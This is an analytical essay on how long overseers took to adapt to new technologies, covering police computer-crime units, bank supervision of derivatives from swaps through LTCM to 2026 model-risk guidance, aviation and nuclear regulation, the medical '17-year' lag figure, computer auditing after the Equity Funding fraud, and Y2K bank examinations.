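British police built a national capacity, lost much of it and had to rebuild it. Ten years after the Metropolitan Police set up its unit, it was still the only dedicated one in England, and fraud squads handled computer crime elsewhere. The unit tried to spread its knowledge through a four-week course at the police staff college. Officers spent a week learning to get evidence from a personal computer and three weeks pursuing fictional hackers, with instructors playing the victims. The organisers wanted every regional force to have at least one person who could investigate an offence under the Computer Misuse Act. Austen told Virus Bulletin that there was no examination and nobody failed, so attendance did not show who could run such an investigation. He also thought a desk sergeant at a local station probably would not understand a victim reporting a computer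 crime.

In 1996 the National Criminal Intelligence Service began Project Trawler, a study of crime involving computers. The Independent later reported growing unease among chief constables and plans for a national squad with specialist sections for different crimes. The National Hi-Tech Crime Unit opened in 2001, five years after the study began and 17 years after the London unit opened. It had a budget of £25 million over three years.

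In 2006 the British government merged the National Hi-Tech Crime Unit, set up in 2001, into the new Serious Organised Crime Agency, which had many other priorities. The next year the Metropolitan Police warned the authority overseeing it that specialist units "can no longer cope with all e-crime" (quoted in Out-Law News). A replacement, the Police Central e-Crime Unit, won the Home Office's backing in 2008. *Combating e-crime* (Jacques, 2008) reported that it would have £7 million over three years and that businesses doubted this would be enough. That was about £2.3 million a year, compared with £8.3 million for the 2001 unit, although the comparison leaves out whatever the Serious Organised Crime Agency still spent on computer crime. In 2013 a National Cyber Crime Unit, part of the new National Crime Agency, took over the national role.

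In 1984 California paid for a two-year project in Santa Clara County, the centre of the computer industry, to bring detectives, prosecutors and companies together. Twenty-two local agencies assigned detectives, who investigated 200 crimes and made 74 arrests. The legislature then rejected a bill to extend the project to five more counties, and it formally ended in March 1988. Two of the reasons, according to the National Institute of Justice study, were that many departments received too few reports to justify a full-time investigator and that they needed their detectives for violent crime and drugs. Five agencies kept an informal group going.

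Both setbacks happened because governments reorganised or withdrew funding, not because the technology had become too hard. Britain took two years to approve a smaller replacement. Its dedicated capacity dates from 2001, but that date alone doesn't show the later setback.

### Units and competence

Little direct evidence exists on how well police examine computers. *Law Enforcement Perceptions of Computer Crime* notes that relatively few studies have documented whether state and local police can investigate computer crimes properly. Willits and Nowacki could not test whether computer crime units worked, and propose comparing the share of cases a department solves before and after it sets one up.

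Departments in states with more complaints about internet crime were no more likely to have a computer crime unit, after accounting for size, type of agency and other differences. Departments may be creating units partly because other departments have them and a modern force is expected to have one. This evidence is only suggestive, since the complaint figures covered whole states and a city's own caseload could be quite different.

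The surveys also count all computer crime units the same, though units with the same name can differ a great deal. Steinmetz and colleagues interviewed detectives, civilian analysts and administrators, and found that some units had far better tools, training and funding than others. Some had police officers do the forensic work, some had civilians do it, and some sent it to another department. The researchers think these differences may affect how sophisticated a case a unit will take on and whether it succeeds.

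The FBI reported 2,400 examinations of computer evidence in 1999. In fiscal 2012 there were more than 13,300, according to *The Roots of CART* (2013), about five and a half times as many. The amount of data grew much faster. Around 2000, the team's caseload of just over 2,000 cases came to 17 terabytes, or roughly 8 gigabytes per case. In 2012 it was about 10,500 terabytes for nearly 10,400 investigations, or about one terabyte each. Software does much of the searching, so the labour per case need not have grown a hundredfold with the data. But a unit that was large enough in 2000 would have been far too small by 2012.

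When units fall behind, seized devices wait to be examined. The Arkansas State Crime Laboratory used to take several months to get to a mobile phone. Forensic Magazine's *Arkansas Crime Lab Eliminates Digital Evidence Backlog* reported in August 2026 that the laboratory had hired more staff, changed its workflow and could now process phones as they arrived. In June it had no unassigned phone cases and none from before March. This shows that money and people can remove a backlog, but it is less evidence about the quality of the examinations, since a laboratory with no queue can still make mistakes.

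Police cannot reach some evidence however many examiners they have. Forensic Focus' *New Magnet Forensics Report Highlights Challenges Shaping Public Sector Digital Investigations* reported in November 2026 that 80% of digital investigators surveyed had struggled to access evidence they believed existed. The survey, Magnet Forensics' *Clearing the path to justice* (2026), drew on more than 300 people who work with digital evidence in the public sector. Magnet sells software for getting data out of locked phones, so it has an interest in the result, and "struggled" could mean anything from a delay to a complete failure. Still, a skilled examiner who cannot unlock a phone cannot check what is on it, so oversight capacity depends on access as well as skill.

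### The stage dates

Each lag is measured from 1974, when Los Angeles gave its fraud detectives responsibility for computer crime. There may have been earlier cases, which would make the lags longer. Measuring from the FBI's programme in 1984 would make every lag ten years shorter, but that programme was an early specialist team, and detectives already had computer cases by then.

The first serious challenge is best dated to 1989, when the National Institute of Justice published its finding that local police were ignoring computers they could not analyse. Three-quarters of police chiefs surveyed in 1986 already expected computer crime to be a potentially significant source of work. There is no firm date for common standards. An International Organization on Computer Evidence existed by 1998, but that does not show that examiners followed its rules.

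Dedicated capacity is the hardest stage to judge. By 1999 the FBI had examiners in more than 50 field offices, but the 2,400 examinations it carried out that year were few for a country where more than 5,000 local departments handled computer crime. In 2020 only about a quarter of local departments had a unit or other designated staff. Large departments reached this stage by 2016 at the latest, a lag of no more than 42 years, if a designated officer is enough to count. Local police as a whole had not reached it by the 2020 survey, so their lag is right-censored at that date.

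| Stage | Date | Lag in years |
|---|---|---|
| 1. First use | 1974 | 0 |
| 2. First serious challenge | 1989 | 15 |
| 3. Common standards | no firm date | unknown |
| 4. Dedicated capacity | not by 2020 | at least 46, right-censored |
| 5. Routine competence | not shown by 2026 | at least 52, right-censored |

Part of the 52 years may reflect a lack of measurement, since good laboratories could have been examining computers reliably for decades without a national test to prove it. The task also kept changing. An examiner who could recover any erased file from a microcomputer in 1989 would have needed different skills to get into a locked phone, much as laboratories that could reliably analyse one person's DNA had to start again with mixtures.

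## Supervision of financial derivatives

Bank supervisors had advantages that local police lacked when computers arrived. They already employed professional examiners with a legal right to inspect a bank's records, and only a few large banks did most of the derivatives trading. Supervisors still took more than a decade to set standards for it, and in 2008 they were again unprepared for risks that had built up partly outside their reach.

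### What a swap hides

A derivative is a contract whose value depends on something else, such as an interest rate, an exchange rate or the price of oil. One common type is the interest rate swap. Suppose a bank takes deposits at a fixed rate and lends $100 million of them at a floating rate, which moves with the market. If market rates fall, the bank earns less on the loans but owes its depositors the same amount. To protect itself, it signs a five-year swap in which it pays another firm the floating rate on $100 million each year and receives a fixed 8%. If the floating rate falls to 6%, the other firm pays the bank the difference of $2 million a year, which makes up for the lost interest on the loans.

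The $100 million is the notional amount, which neither side ever pays and which only sets the size of the other payments. The swap is worth nothing to either firm on the day they sign it. If rates drop to 6% after a year and stay there, the bank can expect four more payments of $2 million, which together are worth about $6.9 million at that point. The bank would lose that amount if the other firm went bankrupt, because a replacement swap would cost that much. The US General Accounting Office (GAO, 1994), which investigates federal agencies for Congress, found the same contrast in a survey of 14 large American institutions. Their derivatives had a notional amount of $6.6 trillion at the end of 1992, but the institutions stood to lose $114 billion, less than 2% of that, if every firm that owed them money failed to pay.

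Balance sheets at the time were little help because accountants could leave many derivatives off them. A rule requiring companies to record all derivatives was still only a proposal in 1996. Even a complete list of swaps would not show an examiner whether they made a bank safer, because that depends on what else the bank owns. A bank with no floating-rate loans could sign the same contract as a bet that rates will fall, and it would lose $2 million a year if they rose to 10%.

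The contract also has to be legal. A British court ruled that a local council had no authority to sign swaps, which invalidated the contracts of about 130 councils. More than 75 dealers lost a total of about $178 million.

### From products to controls

The period measured here begins in 1981, when IBM and the World Bank swapped payments on debts in different currencies, a deal usually considered the start of the modern swap market. Supervisors were partly prepared. Douglas Harris, an adviser at the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, told American Banker that the three federal bank agencies had all issued guidance in 1981 on futures and forwards, which are contracts to buy or sell something later at a price agreed now. The OCC's guidance also limited how long certain contracts could last.

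Derivatives soon became a large business. At the seven biggest bank dealers, trading of all kinds grew from about 4% of gross revenue in 1986 to more than 10% in 1992. The 1988 Basel Accord, an international agreement, required banks to hold capital, mostly shareholders' money, to absorb losses if the other party to a derivative failed to pay. For the swap above, the accord's formula took the $6.9 million, added $0.5 million to allow for future changes, halved the total and required capital of 8% of the result, or about $300,000. It did not cover the risk that rates would move against the bank.

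The first thorough standards came from the industry. In July 1993 the Group of Thirty, whose members include central bankers and commercial bankers, published recommended practices and a survey of 80 dealers. The survey found that 15% of the dealers did not value their trading positions at current market prices, and 39% did not run stress tests, which estimate what a large, unexpected price change would do to a firm. Even among the large dealers, a fifth did not run them.

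The OCC followed on October 27, 1993 with a circular, BC-277, and answered banks' many questions about it in a later bulletin (OCC, 1994). The circular told a bank's directors to set limits on each kind of risk and to have people who did not work for the traders measure it. Harris said the OCC had moved away from restricting particular contracts and toward examining how banks managed their risks. This made sense, as banks could invent contracts faster than anyone could write rules for them, but it also made supervisors depend on what banks told them about their own risks. Harris acknowledged that banks' quarterly reports gave notional amounts without separating trades for customers from bets with the bank's own money.

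GAO's report of May 1994 was the first serious challenge. It put the worldwide notional amount of derivatives at the end of 1992 at $12.1 trillion or more and found that 15 closely connected American dealers did much of the US trading in privately negotiated derivatives. Federal examiners could inspect only the seven that were banks. Five of the others belonged to securities firms and three to insurance companies, and the derivatives business was growing faster at both than at banks. GAO's head, Charles Bowsher, told Congress in his testimony *Financial Derivatives* (1994) that from 1990 to 1992 it had grown by 41% at banks, 77% at securities firms and 100% at insurers.

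GAO also reviewed 26 examination reports on the seven banks. The examiners had looked at derivatives at every bank at least once a year and had found at least 12 cases of banks valuing their positions inaccurately. But they often accepted a bank's internal controls, such as the rules that keep traders within their limits, without testing them much. An OCC examiner said the agency lacked the resources to test one bank's controls extensively.

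Several large losses followed. In December 1994 Orange County, California, filed for bankruptcy after its treasurer lost about $1.7 billion on investments made largely with borrowed money. Two months later Barings, a 200-year-old British bank, collapsed because one employee had lost more than $1 billion on futures and options. The employee both made the trades and recorded them in the bank's books, which made the losses easy to hide. Barings' internal auditors had reported this weakness, but managers had done nothing. The two cases show that a basic failure of supervision could be as dangerous as a flaw in the mathematics. They are weak evidence about American bank examiners, since one involved a county and the other a foreign bank.

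GAO's follow-up, *Financial Derivatives* (November 1996), found that bank examinations had improved. GAO compared the 1993 and 1994 examinations of three of the seven banks, and the later ones focused more clearly on how the banks managed derivatives risk. In June 1994 the OCC set up a Risk Analysis Division to help examiners evaluate banks' models. Federal Reserve examiners had analysed one bank's model for pricing mortgage-backed securities and criticised its use of a mathematical technique. By the mid-1990s, some supervisors could evaluate such models in detail.

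The follow-up also gives a notional total of $55.7 trillion for March 1995, more than four times the $12.1 trillion recorded just over two years earlier, in 1992. The market was growing quickly, but these totals can't be used to measure how quickly. The later one comes from the first comprehensive survey by central banks, which covered 26 countries, while the earlier one was a minimum pieced together from the best data available.

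### Borrowing the banks' models

Supervisors next had to decide how much capital a bank needed in case prices moved against it. In 1993 an international committee of supervisors proposed a standard formula. Banks objected that it would be cumbersome and inaccurate, and American supervisors came to agree that it would not work for banks that traded heavily. The rule they issued in September 1996 used the banks' own estimates of value at risk.

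Value at risk is the loss that a bank should only rarely exceed on its trading positions over a given period. One way to estimate it is to calculate what the price changes from each of the last 500 days would do to today's positions, then rank the results. The fifth-worst result is roughly the one-day value at risk at 99% confidence. If it is $10 million, the bank should lose more than that on about one day in 100. The estimate doesn't show how much more the bank could lose, and it will be misleadingly low if the 500 days were calm.

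Supervisors allowed for some of this. The rule measured value at risk over ten days and required capital of at least three times the average over the previous 60 business days, or the previous day's figure if that was larger. Banks also had to compare the model's daily estimates with actual trading results. With an accurate model, losses should exceed the estimate on two or three days out of 250. If they exceeded it on ten days or more, supervisors could raise the multiplier from three to four. An accurate model would have about a three in 10,000 chance of failing that badly, as long as one day's result did not affect the next.

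This check, called backtesting, lets an overseer see that a model's predictions are failing without understanding how the model works. But it mostly measures performance on ordinary days, so a model could pass for years and still be badly wrong about a crisis unlike anything in its data.

The agencies also created special programmes for the largest banks, the OCC in 1995 and the Federal Reserve in 1997. By September 1999 each programme covered about 30 institutions. The OCC kept a team of examiners at each bank all year, while the Federal Reserve did more of its work off site, partly because some of its staff feared that working alongside a bank's managers would make examiners less independent.

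GAO's *Risk-Focused Bank Examinations* (2000) describes how examiners shifted from reviewing individual loans and transactions to verify a bank's balance sheet to concentrating on its controls. They did so because a large bank could change its risks so quickly that the previous month's transactions revealed little. To find out where the risks were, examiners relied on the bank's own information systems and models. GAO saw this as a central weakness, because supervisors depended on the same tools they were supposed to evaluate.

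Banks were also hard to compare. Each firm designed its model around its own business, and two models could give different estimates for the same positions, so banks with similar risks might be treated differently. Some firms argued from their models that they needed less capital than the rules required. Supervisors replied that nobody had yet seen how reliable these models were under extreme stress, when losses are likely to be largest.

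Examiners also relied on the banks' auditors to test internal controls. In 1996 they told GAO that this was partly why they did not test the controls extensively themselves. At three of the seven banks, GAO found no evidence that examiners had looked at the internal auditors' working papers. The OCC had a division that reviewed the quality of its supervision, but the division could complete only about three reviews of individual large-bank examinations a year, so covering 30 banks would take a decade.

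The closing pages of GAO's report describe the agencies' specialists and training programs but give no number of examiners or vacancies, so the size of any shortage is unknown. The OCC admitted that it did not have enough experts to provide every skill at every large bank. It moved specialists between banks and had begun hiring retired examiners on contract. The Federal Reserve was most worried about losing its experienced examiners, whom private firms could pay more.

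### Long-Term Capital Management

Long-Term Capital Management (LTCM) showed in 1998 what examiners could miss by looking at one bank at a time. LTCM was a hedge fund, a lightly regulated fund for wealthy investors and institutions, and its partners included two Nobel laureates and a former vice chairman of the Federal Reserve. It mostly bet that unusual gaps between the prices of similar investments would narrow, and it borrowed heavily to make small gains worthwhile. *Hedge Funds, Leverage, and the Lessons of Long-Term Capital Management* (1999), a report by the President's Working Group on Financial Markets, puts the fund's assets at more than $125 billion in August 1998. Its capital had been $4.8 billion at the start of the year, so a fall of less than 4% in the value of those assets would have wiped out that much capital.

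That month Russia stopped payments on some of its debt, and investors everywhere rushed into the safest investments. The gaps widened instead of narrowing. LTCM had spread its money around the world, but it was making much the same bet in each market, so it lost in many of them at once. It lost $1.8 billion in August alone. On September 23, at talks hosted by the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, 14 firms agreed to put about $3.6 billion into the fund in return for a 90% stake.

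Nobody who dealt with LTCM knew the full extent of its risks. GAO's *Long-Term Capital Management* (1999) reports that the fund had more than 75 trading partners and $1.4 trillion of derivatives by notional amount. If it had failed, its top 17 partners might have lost $3 billion to $5 billion in total, an average of roughly $180 million to $290 million each, which large firms could survive. Supervisors looked for problems among each firm's largest exposures, and LTCM was not one of these at any firm. The greater danger was that all these firms would try to sell the same investments at once, driving down prices even for firms that had never dealt with LTCM.

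GAO had recommended in 1994 that supervisors regularly collect data on whom the major dealers were exposed to. It argued that the data would reveal concentrations across the industry, the kind of risk that later appeared in the LTCM crisis. The supervisors refused, saying that exposures changed too often for quarterly figures to be useful and that examiners could already see each bank's exposures.

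Still, the data might not have been enough. LTCM had given its trading partners collateral that covered most of what it owed them at the time, so the total of their unsecured exposures would have been small. Supervisors would also have needed to know the size of the fund's positions and how hard they would be to sell. Some of the trading partners were affiliates of securities firms, and no federal agency examined those affiliates. LTCM's ratio of assets to capital was not an obvious warning either. GAO calculated it as 28 to one, compared with 30 to one at Merrill Lynch and 34 to one at Goldman Sachs, although those firms had other sources of income and, according to their regulator, less volatile assets.

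The banks' models also understated the risk. LTCM maintained that its fund was about as risky as investing in the US stock market without borrowed money. The Working Group thought the fund's lenders had either accepted this claim or had models that gave similar results. LTCM and its lenders had both relied on recent prices from a calmer period, so an examiner who used a bank's model to check the bank's dealings with LTCM would probably have underestimated the risk as well.

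### The 2000 Act and the 2008 crisis

In December 2000, Congress passed the Commodity Futures Modernization Act, which removed most privately negotiated derivatives between large institutions from the jurisdiction of the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), the futures regulator. The act also sharply limited the authority of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) over them. One purpose was to remove the risk that a court would declare swaps illegal futures contracts, a concern GAO had described in 1994. Supervisors could still examine derivatives at banks.

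By 2008 the danger had spread to new products, including credit default swaps, which pay out if a borrower defaults, much like insurance. A unit of the insurer American International Group (AIG) had sold this protection on hundreds of billions of dollars of debt, some of it backed by risky American mortgages. As those investments lost value, the buyers of the protection demanded collateral that AIG could not provide. On September 16, 2008, the Federal Reserve agreed to lend AIG $85 billion. The AIG unit was one of the insurers' affiliates dealing in derivatives, a fast-growing group that GAO had warned about 14 years earlier.

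The Dodd-Frank Act of July 2010 gave the CFTC and the SEC authority over most swaps. Dealers had to register and report their trades, and from 2013 firms had to send many standard swaps through a clearing house, which stands between the two sides of each trade. Suppose A owes B $5 million, B owes C the same amount, and C owes it to A. If A fails, B still owes C $5 million and may be unable to pay. If all three trades go through a clearing house, the debts cancel out. The clearing house also takes collateral from its members and can see all the trades it has cleared for them, so it is less likely to miss a very large position.

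Central clearing deals with part of what went wrong at LTCM, but custom-made contracts often stay outside it, and a trading firm can spread its positions across several clearing houses. Each clearing house also uses a model to decide how much collateral to demand. Supervisors still have to judge that model, and a mistake in it could now affect every member.

In 2009 the Basel committee told banks to add a second value-at-risk calculation using a past period of severe losses, because calculations based on calm years had left banks with too little capital. In April 2011 the OCC and the Federal Reserve issued joint guidance on model risk, the danger that a bank loses money or makes bad decisions because a model is wrong or someone misuses it. They wanted competent people who had not built a model to challenge its assumptions and test its results. Examiners could then assess how well the bank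 had done this without rebuilding every model themselves.

The agencies replaced that guidance after 15 years, on April 17, 2026. According to the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the new version sets no enforceable standards, and examiners will not criticise a bank for failing to follow it. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) attributes the change to experience, industry feedback and advances in modelling, and expects the new version to matter most to institutions with more than $30 billion in assets. The change may spare banks some pointless paperwork, but a supervisor who finds that nobody has properly checked a model now has a weaker basis for insisting that the bank check it.

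The OCC's bulletin also leaves out generative AI and AI agents, on the grounds that they are new and changing rapidly. The agencies said they would ask for information about how banks use them. The 1993 circular came 12 years after the first swaps, so a gap at this stage is not unusual, but for now even the voluntary standards do not cover these systems.

### Expertise or political will

Some people think supervisors failed because they didn't understand derivatives, while others think supervisors and Congress understood enough but chose not to act.

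There is good evidence that political will was lacking, in decisions that did not require advanced mathematics. GAO told Congress in 1994 which dealers were outside federal supervision and recommended closing the gap. It repeated the warning in 1996 and 1999. In 1998 the CFTC, then led by Brooksley Born, asked for comments on whether swaps needed more regulation. The heads of the Treasury, the Federal Reserve and the SEC objected publicly, and Congress temporarily stopped the CFTC from writing new rules. Even after LTCM, when the Working Group proposed giving the SEC and the CFTC more information about the unregulated affiliates, Fed chairman Alan Greenspan did not endorse the proposal. At a House hearing in May 1999, a member described this as "a very diplomatic declination by note".

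Greenspan and others believed that lenders would watch hedge funds carefully because they had more to lose than supervisors did. Days before the LTCM rescue, Greenspan told Congress that hedge funds were "strongly regulated by those who lend the money." This judgment about how banks behave was wrong in this case. Whether to call it a failure of expertise or of will depends on whether better-informed officials would have thought differently.

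The best evidence that supervisors lacked expertise comes from cases where they already had the power to act. The Federal Reserve could inspect every aspect of the banks that lent to LTCM. It surveyed several large banks about hedge funds in late 1997 and early 1998 and concluded that the banks' procedures were adequate, but its examiners did not check what the banks were doing in practice. AIG's federal supervisor, the Office of Thrift Supervision, did not make it reduce its exposure in time. In 2004 the SEC gained some oversight of the five largest investment banks as whole groups, in exchange for letting them use their own models to calculate capital. By the end of September 2008 all five had failed, agreed to a sale or become bank holding companies, and the SEC shut the programme down.

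However, when examiners returned to the banks after LTCM's near-collapse, with the same training and powers as before, they quickly found serious weaknesses in how the banks had dealt with hedge funds. This suggests that they had missed these weaknesses less because they lacked technical skill than because they had not looked in the right place. Hiring more experts would not necessarily have helped supervisors assess LTCM's models either, since the fund's own partners were some of the world's leading experts and got the risks wrong.

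A lack of political will seems to explain the delay in supervising all the dealers, since Congress knew about the gap for 16 years before it passed Dodd-Frank. It seems to explain less about what happened inside the banks and at AIG. If Congress had extended supervision in 1994, the new supervisors would probably have relied on firms' models, as the bank examiners did and the SEC later did.

The two causes are also hard to separate because expertise costs money. Philipp Paech, a professor of financial law, argues in *Governing the Digital Economy Demands a Post-Financial-Crisis Scale of Commitment* (2026) that firms knew far more than their regulators before 2008, and that later reforms worked where governments paid for skilled supervisors and better data. Governments could have paid for both earlier, but they weren't persuaded to until the crisis.

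### The stage dates

These dates apply to American bank supervisors. Common standards date from January 1998, when the market risk capital rule became binding. The 1993 circular was only guidance and applied only to national banks. For the whole market, including securities firms and insurers, 2013 would be a better date because compulsory clearing began that year, and the lag would be 32 years.

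Dedicated capacity dates from 1997, when both agencies had programmes for the largest banks. That date is lenient, since the OCC still had too few experts three years later. Routine competence cannot be dated because no agency has published a suitable measure of it, such as how often examiners find errors planted in a bank's model. Backtesting is not a suitable measure because it tests the models rather than the people who check them.

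| Stage | Date | Lag in years |
|---|---|---|
| 1. First use | 1981 | 0 |
| 2. First serious challenge | 1994 | 13 |
| 3. Common standards | 1998 | 17 |
| 4. Dedicated capacity | 1997 | 16 |
| 5. Routine competence | not shown by 2026 | at least 45, right-censored |

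## Aviation, nuclear power, medicine, auditing and the year 2000 problem

American courts waited 12 years for common standards on DNA evidence, and bank supervisors took 16 years to build dedicated capacity for derivatives. Both fields are well documented partly because things went wrong in them, so a base rate drawn only from such cases may overstate how long oversight takes to adapt. Other overseers seem to have moved much faster. The first federal aviation inspector had rules to enforce within a month of his appointment, and in the late 1990s bank supervisors checked thousands of institutions for the year 2000 problem in about two years. How fast these cases were depends a good deal on the date from which they are measured.

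### Aviation

The Wright brothers made the first powered flight in 1903, and for the next 23 years no federal agency licensed civilian pilots or inspected their aircraft. Some Americans distrusted government interference or wanted to leave regulation to the states, according to the U.S. Centennial of Flight Commission, but a board appointed by President Coolidge favoured federal rules. Industry leaders also favoured them, believing that aircraft could not reach their commercial potential without federal action, according to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA 2012). Coolidge signed the Air Commerce Act on May 20, 1926. Three days later Western Air Express became one of the first American airlines to offer regular passenger service, according to RealClearHistory's *FAA Chronological History, From 1926-96* (2020).

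The 23 years therefore mostly measure how long flying took to become a business and how long Congress took to regulate it, so they are weak evidence of how quickly inspectors learn.

The Commerce Department moved quickly once the law existed. The FAA's *The First Federal Aviation Inspector* describes how Ralph Lockwood, a wartime pilot and later a test pilot, joined the department's new Aeronautics Branch on December 6, 1926. He tested his first aircraft the next day, before there were any rules for the test, and helped draft the rules that the Branch issued on December 31. The Branch hired 15 inspectors in its first fiscal year and hoped to have 50 a year later. By fiscal 1929 it had nine district or regional offices.

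Those offices also investigated accidents, so inspectors could learn from crashes what their inspections had missed. In March 1931 a Fokker airliner lost a wing over Kansas, killing the football coach Knute Rockne and seven others. Moisture could weaken the glue inside the wooden wing, and inspectors could not see the damage without removing the plywood skin. The Branch temporarily barred aircraft of that type from carrying passengers and demanded closer inspections.

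But investigators from the same agency might have to judge their own colleagues. After a crash in 1935 killed Senator Bronson Cutting, they put much of the blame on the airline, while a Senate committee blamed the agency's navigation aids. In 1938 Congress gave accident investigation to a separate board. Apart from two years in an independent authority, the inspectors remained in the Commerce Department until 1958, when Congress created the Federal Aviation Agency. By then two airliners had collided over the Grand Canyon, killing 128 people, and the new agency's most urgent job was to control air traffic.

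### Nuclear power

Congress regulated nuclear power much sooner. Scientists started the first reactor in December 1942, and less than four years later the Atomic Energy Act of 1946 put the technology under a civilian Atomic Energy Commission. The government had built the first reactors itself and already employed many of the people who understood them. The Commission had a committee of reactor safety experts by 1947, nine years before it issued the first construction permits for privately owned power plants.

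However, a second law, passed in 1954, required the Commission both to promote nuclear power and to regulate it. In 1956 its safety advisers said there was not enough evidence that a reactor planned near Detroit would be safe. The Commission issued the permit anyway, and the advisers had no power to stop the project.

The most serious challenge concerned the emergency systems that are supposed to flood an overheating reactor with water. In small-scale tests around 1970, much of the water failed to reach the core. The Atomic Energy Commission held public hearings in 1972 and 1973, where some of its own specialists testified that they doubted the methods used to show the systems would work. Congress then split the Commission. The new Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which had no duty to promote the industry, opened in January 1975.

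Aviation inspectors had learned from crashes, but nuclear regulators, despite their independence, did not learn enough from a near miss. In 1977 a valve stuck open at a reactor in Ohio, and the operators mistakenly cut back the emergency cooling water. Regulators knew about the incident, but no effective warning reached the operators of Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, who made much the same mistake in March 1979 and partly melted a reactor core.

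### Medicine and the 17-year figure

Writers on health care often say that research takes an average of 17 years to reach practice. The usual source is a short review article by Balas and Boren (2000), *Managing Clinical Knowledge for Health Care Improvement*. For each of nine procedures, they divided a recent rate of use by the number of years since a landmark trial to get an annual increase. Mammography, for instance, had reached 70.4% use about 15 years after a 1982 trial, or 4.7 percentage points a year.

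Use of the nine procedures rose by an average of 3.2 percentage points a year, and at that pace a procedure would go from 0% to 50% in 15.6 years. Getting a study published accounts for roughly the remaining year. Balas and Boren estimated that evidence takes at least 6.3 years to reach reviews, papers and textbooks. They subtracted this from the 15.6 years and attributed the other 9.3 years to putting the evidence into practice, though nobody had observed that period directly.

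The calculation assumes that use rises in a straight line, and its results vary widely between procedures. The same formula gives about 8.5 years for cholesterol screening and 45 years for drugs that dissolve clots after a heart attack. Averaging the nine procedures' times, instead of averaging their rates first, gives about 20 years. The 50% threshold is also arbitrary, and Balas and Boren themselves asked whether reaching it should count as success.

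Morris, Wooding and Grant (2011), in *The answer is 17 years, what is the question*, reviewed 23 papers on delays in medical research and found few that were comparable. Three arrived at 17 years but measured different things, so their agreement does little to confirm the figure. Besides Balas and Boren's, one traced citations back through four generations of research on the care of newborns and found lags of 13 to 21 years. Another gave 17 years as the upper limit for getting a drug from discovery to market. Morris and colleagues suggest that old records may be too poor to show longer lags, which would push different estimates toward a similar ceiling.

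Morris and colleagues found that Balas and Boren had relied on a study in which one step took from 6 to 13 years. Allowing for that range changes their estimate from 17 years to between 17 and 23. Morris and colleagues doubted that a single average was possible or even desirable, because the variation matters and some delay is needed to ensure a treatment is safe.

The figure has changed as people have repeated it. The National Academies' *Crossing the Quality Chasm* (2001) cites Balas and Boren for a lag of "about 15 to 20 years" between the discovery of better treatments and their use in routine care. *From COVID-19 research to vaccine application* describes the 17-year figure as deduced from the 23 papers that Morris and colleagues reviewed. That makes the figure appear to rest on many studies, but only one of those papers had measured the time to use in practice.

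Even a better estimate would measure adoption, not competence. A doctor can give a flu vaccine without being able to judge the trial behind it, and Balas and Boren cite a survey in which 75% of physicians admitted trouble with statistics common in medical journals. Fast adoption can also be a bad sign. Morris and colleagues mention that for 25 years doctors widely gave lidocaine to heart attack patients as a preventive treatment, with no evidence that it worked. The 17-year figure should therefore not be treated as an absorption lag when calculating a base rate for oversight.

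### Auditing computerised books

Auditors check whether a company's accounts give a fair picture of its finances. They traditionally did this by following a paper trail from one record to the next, and computers broke that trail. Compact's *Automation and IT audit* recalls Dutch audit staff in the 1960s reporting in despair that a client had bought a computer.

Many auditors responded by auditing around the computer. Suppose a machine turns 10,000 sales slips into a printed list and a total. The auditor picks 50 slips, works out by hand what each entry should be, and looks for those entries in the printout. This requires no knowledge of computers, but it works only if the slips are genuine and the printout accurately lists what the machine holds. To audit through the computer, an auditor tests the program itself, for instance by entering invented sales with known correct results, or runs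 a separate program on the company's files.

The fraud at Equity Funding, a Los Angeles company, showed that a printout could mislead. The company sold mutual fund shares and life insurance as a package, and customers borrowed against the shares to pay their premiums. Its managers invented income for at least nine years, and annual audits did not expose them. In 1973 a disgruntled former employee talked to a securities analyst, according to *How to audit a known fraud* (Grosman, 1976). Grosman worked for Touche Ross, which audited the company after it collapsed.

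The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA) appointed a committee to decide whether auditing standards needed to change. Its *Report of the Special Committee on Equity Funding* (1975) describes how Equity Funding deceived its auditors in 1972. About 61% of the customer loans on the books were fictitious, so staff had the computer print the real loans repeatedly until the list added up to the inflated total. The list left out borrowers' names and the first two digits of each loan number, which hid the repetition, and every line led to a genuine file. When the auditors wanted to write to a borrower whose loan appeared twice, the extra letter went to an employee or a friend, who confirmed the debt.

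Newspapers called it a computer fraud, but the committee preferred "computer-assisted fraud" because managers had made the main false entries by hand and used the computer to hide them. It concluded that auditors could have caught the fraud without any knowledge of computer auditing and that computer records required no new standards. The profession was judging its own rules, so it had an interest in that answer. But Grosman, whose firm had not done the earlier audits, also thought the computer's role had been exaggerated. For the first several years, the fraud required one false entry a month or a quarter and did not involve a computer.

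One of Grosman's figures suggests that a computer check would have helped. In April 1973 the company's ledger showed about $108 million of customer loans, while the detailed computer file held only $43 million. An auditor who had totaled that file independently would have found the $65 million gap, and one who had insisted on a list with names might have found it too. In 1975 a jury convicted three of the accountants involved, which is another reason not to treat the scandal as a simple case of honest auditors defeated by technology.

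Some auditors had begun to specialise before the scandal. The Electronic Data Processing Auditors Association, now called ISACA, started in Los Angeles in 1969. It nearly collapsed in 1971, when most of its board resigned, and restarted the next year. According to ISACA, it published its first guide to good practice in 1975 and introduced the Certified Information Systems Auditor qualification in 1978. More than 200 people received the qualification after the first examination in 1981. Membership rose from 1,500 in 1976 to more than 9,000 in 1986.

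The wider profession acted in 1974, when the AICPA issued Statement on Auditing Standards No. 3. It required auditors to consider how computers affected a company's internal controls, and the AICPA later prepared a guide to testing those controls. Singleton and Flesher's *A 25-year retrospective on the IIA's SAC projects* describes a shortage of literature on the subject from 1954 to 1977. In 1977 the Institute of Internal Auditors published a study that was one of the first major attempts to set down what computer auditors knew. It published further studies in 1991, 1994 and 2001, as small computers and other changes kept altering the work.

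### The year 2000 problem

Many old programs stored only the last two digits of a year, so they recorded both 1900 and 2000 as 00. A program calculating the interest on a loan from 1999 to 2000 might subtract 99 from 00 and get minus 99 years. Five federal agencies supervised about 22,000 American banks, savings institutions and credit unions, nearly all of which relied on computers.

*Year 2000 Computing Crisis* (Brock 1998), GAO testimony to Congress, gives the chronology. In June 1996 the agencies jointly warned the heads of the institutions, and in May 1997 they issued common examination procedures. They finished a first assessment by the end of that year. Three of the agencies found that more than 5,000 institutions, most of them credit unions, were not dealing with the problem adequately. Examiners then visited the institutions and their main software suppliers, and these visits were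 due to finish by the end of June 1998.

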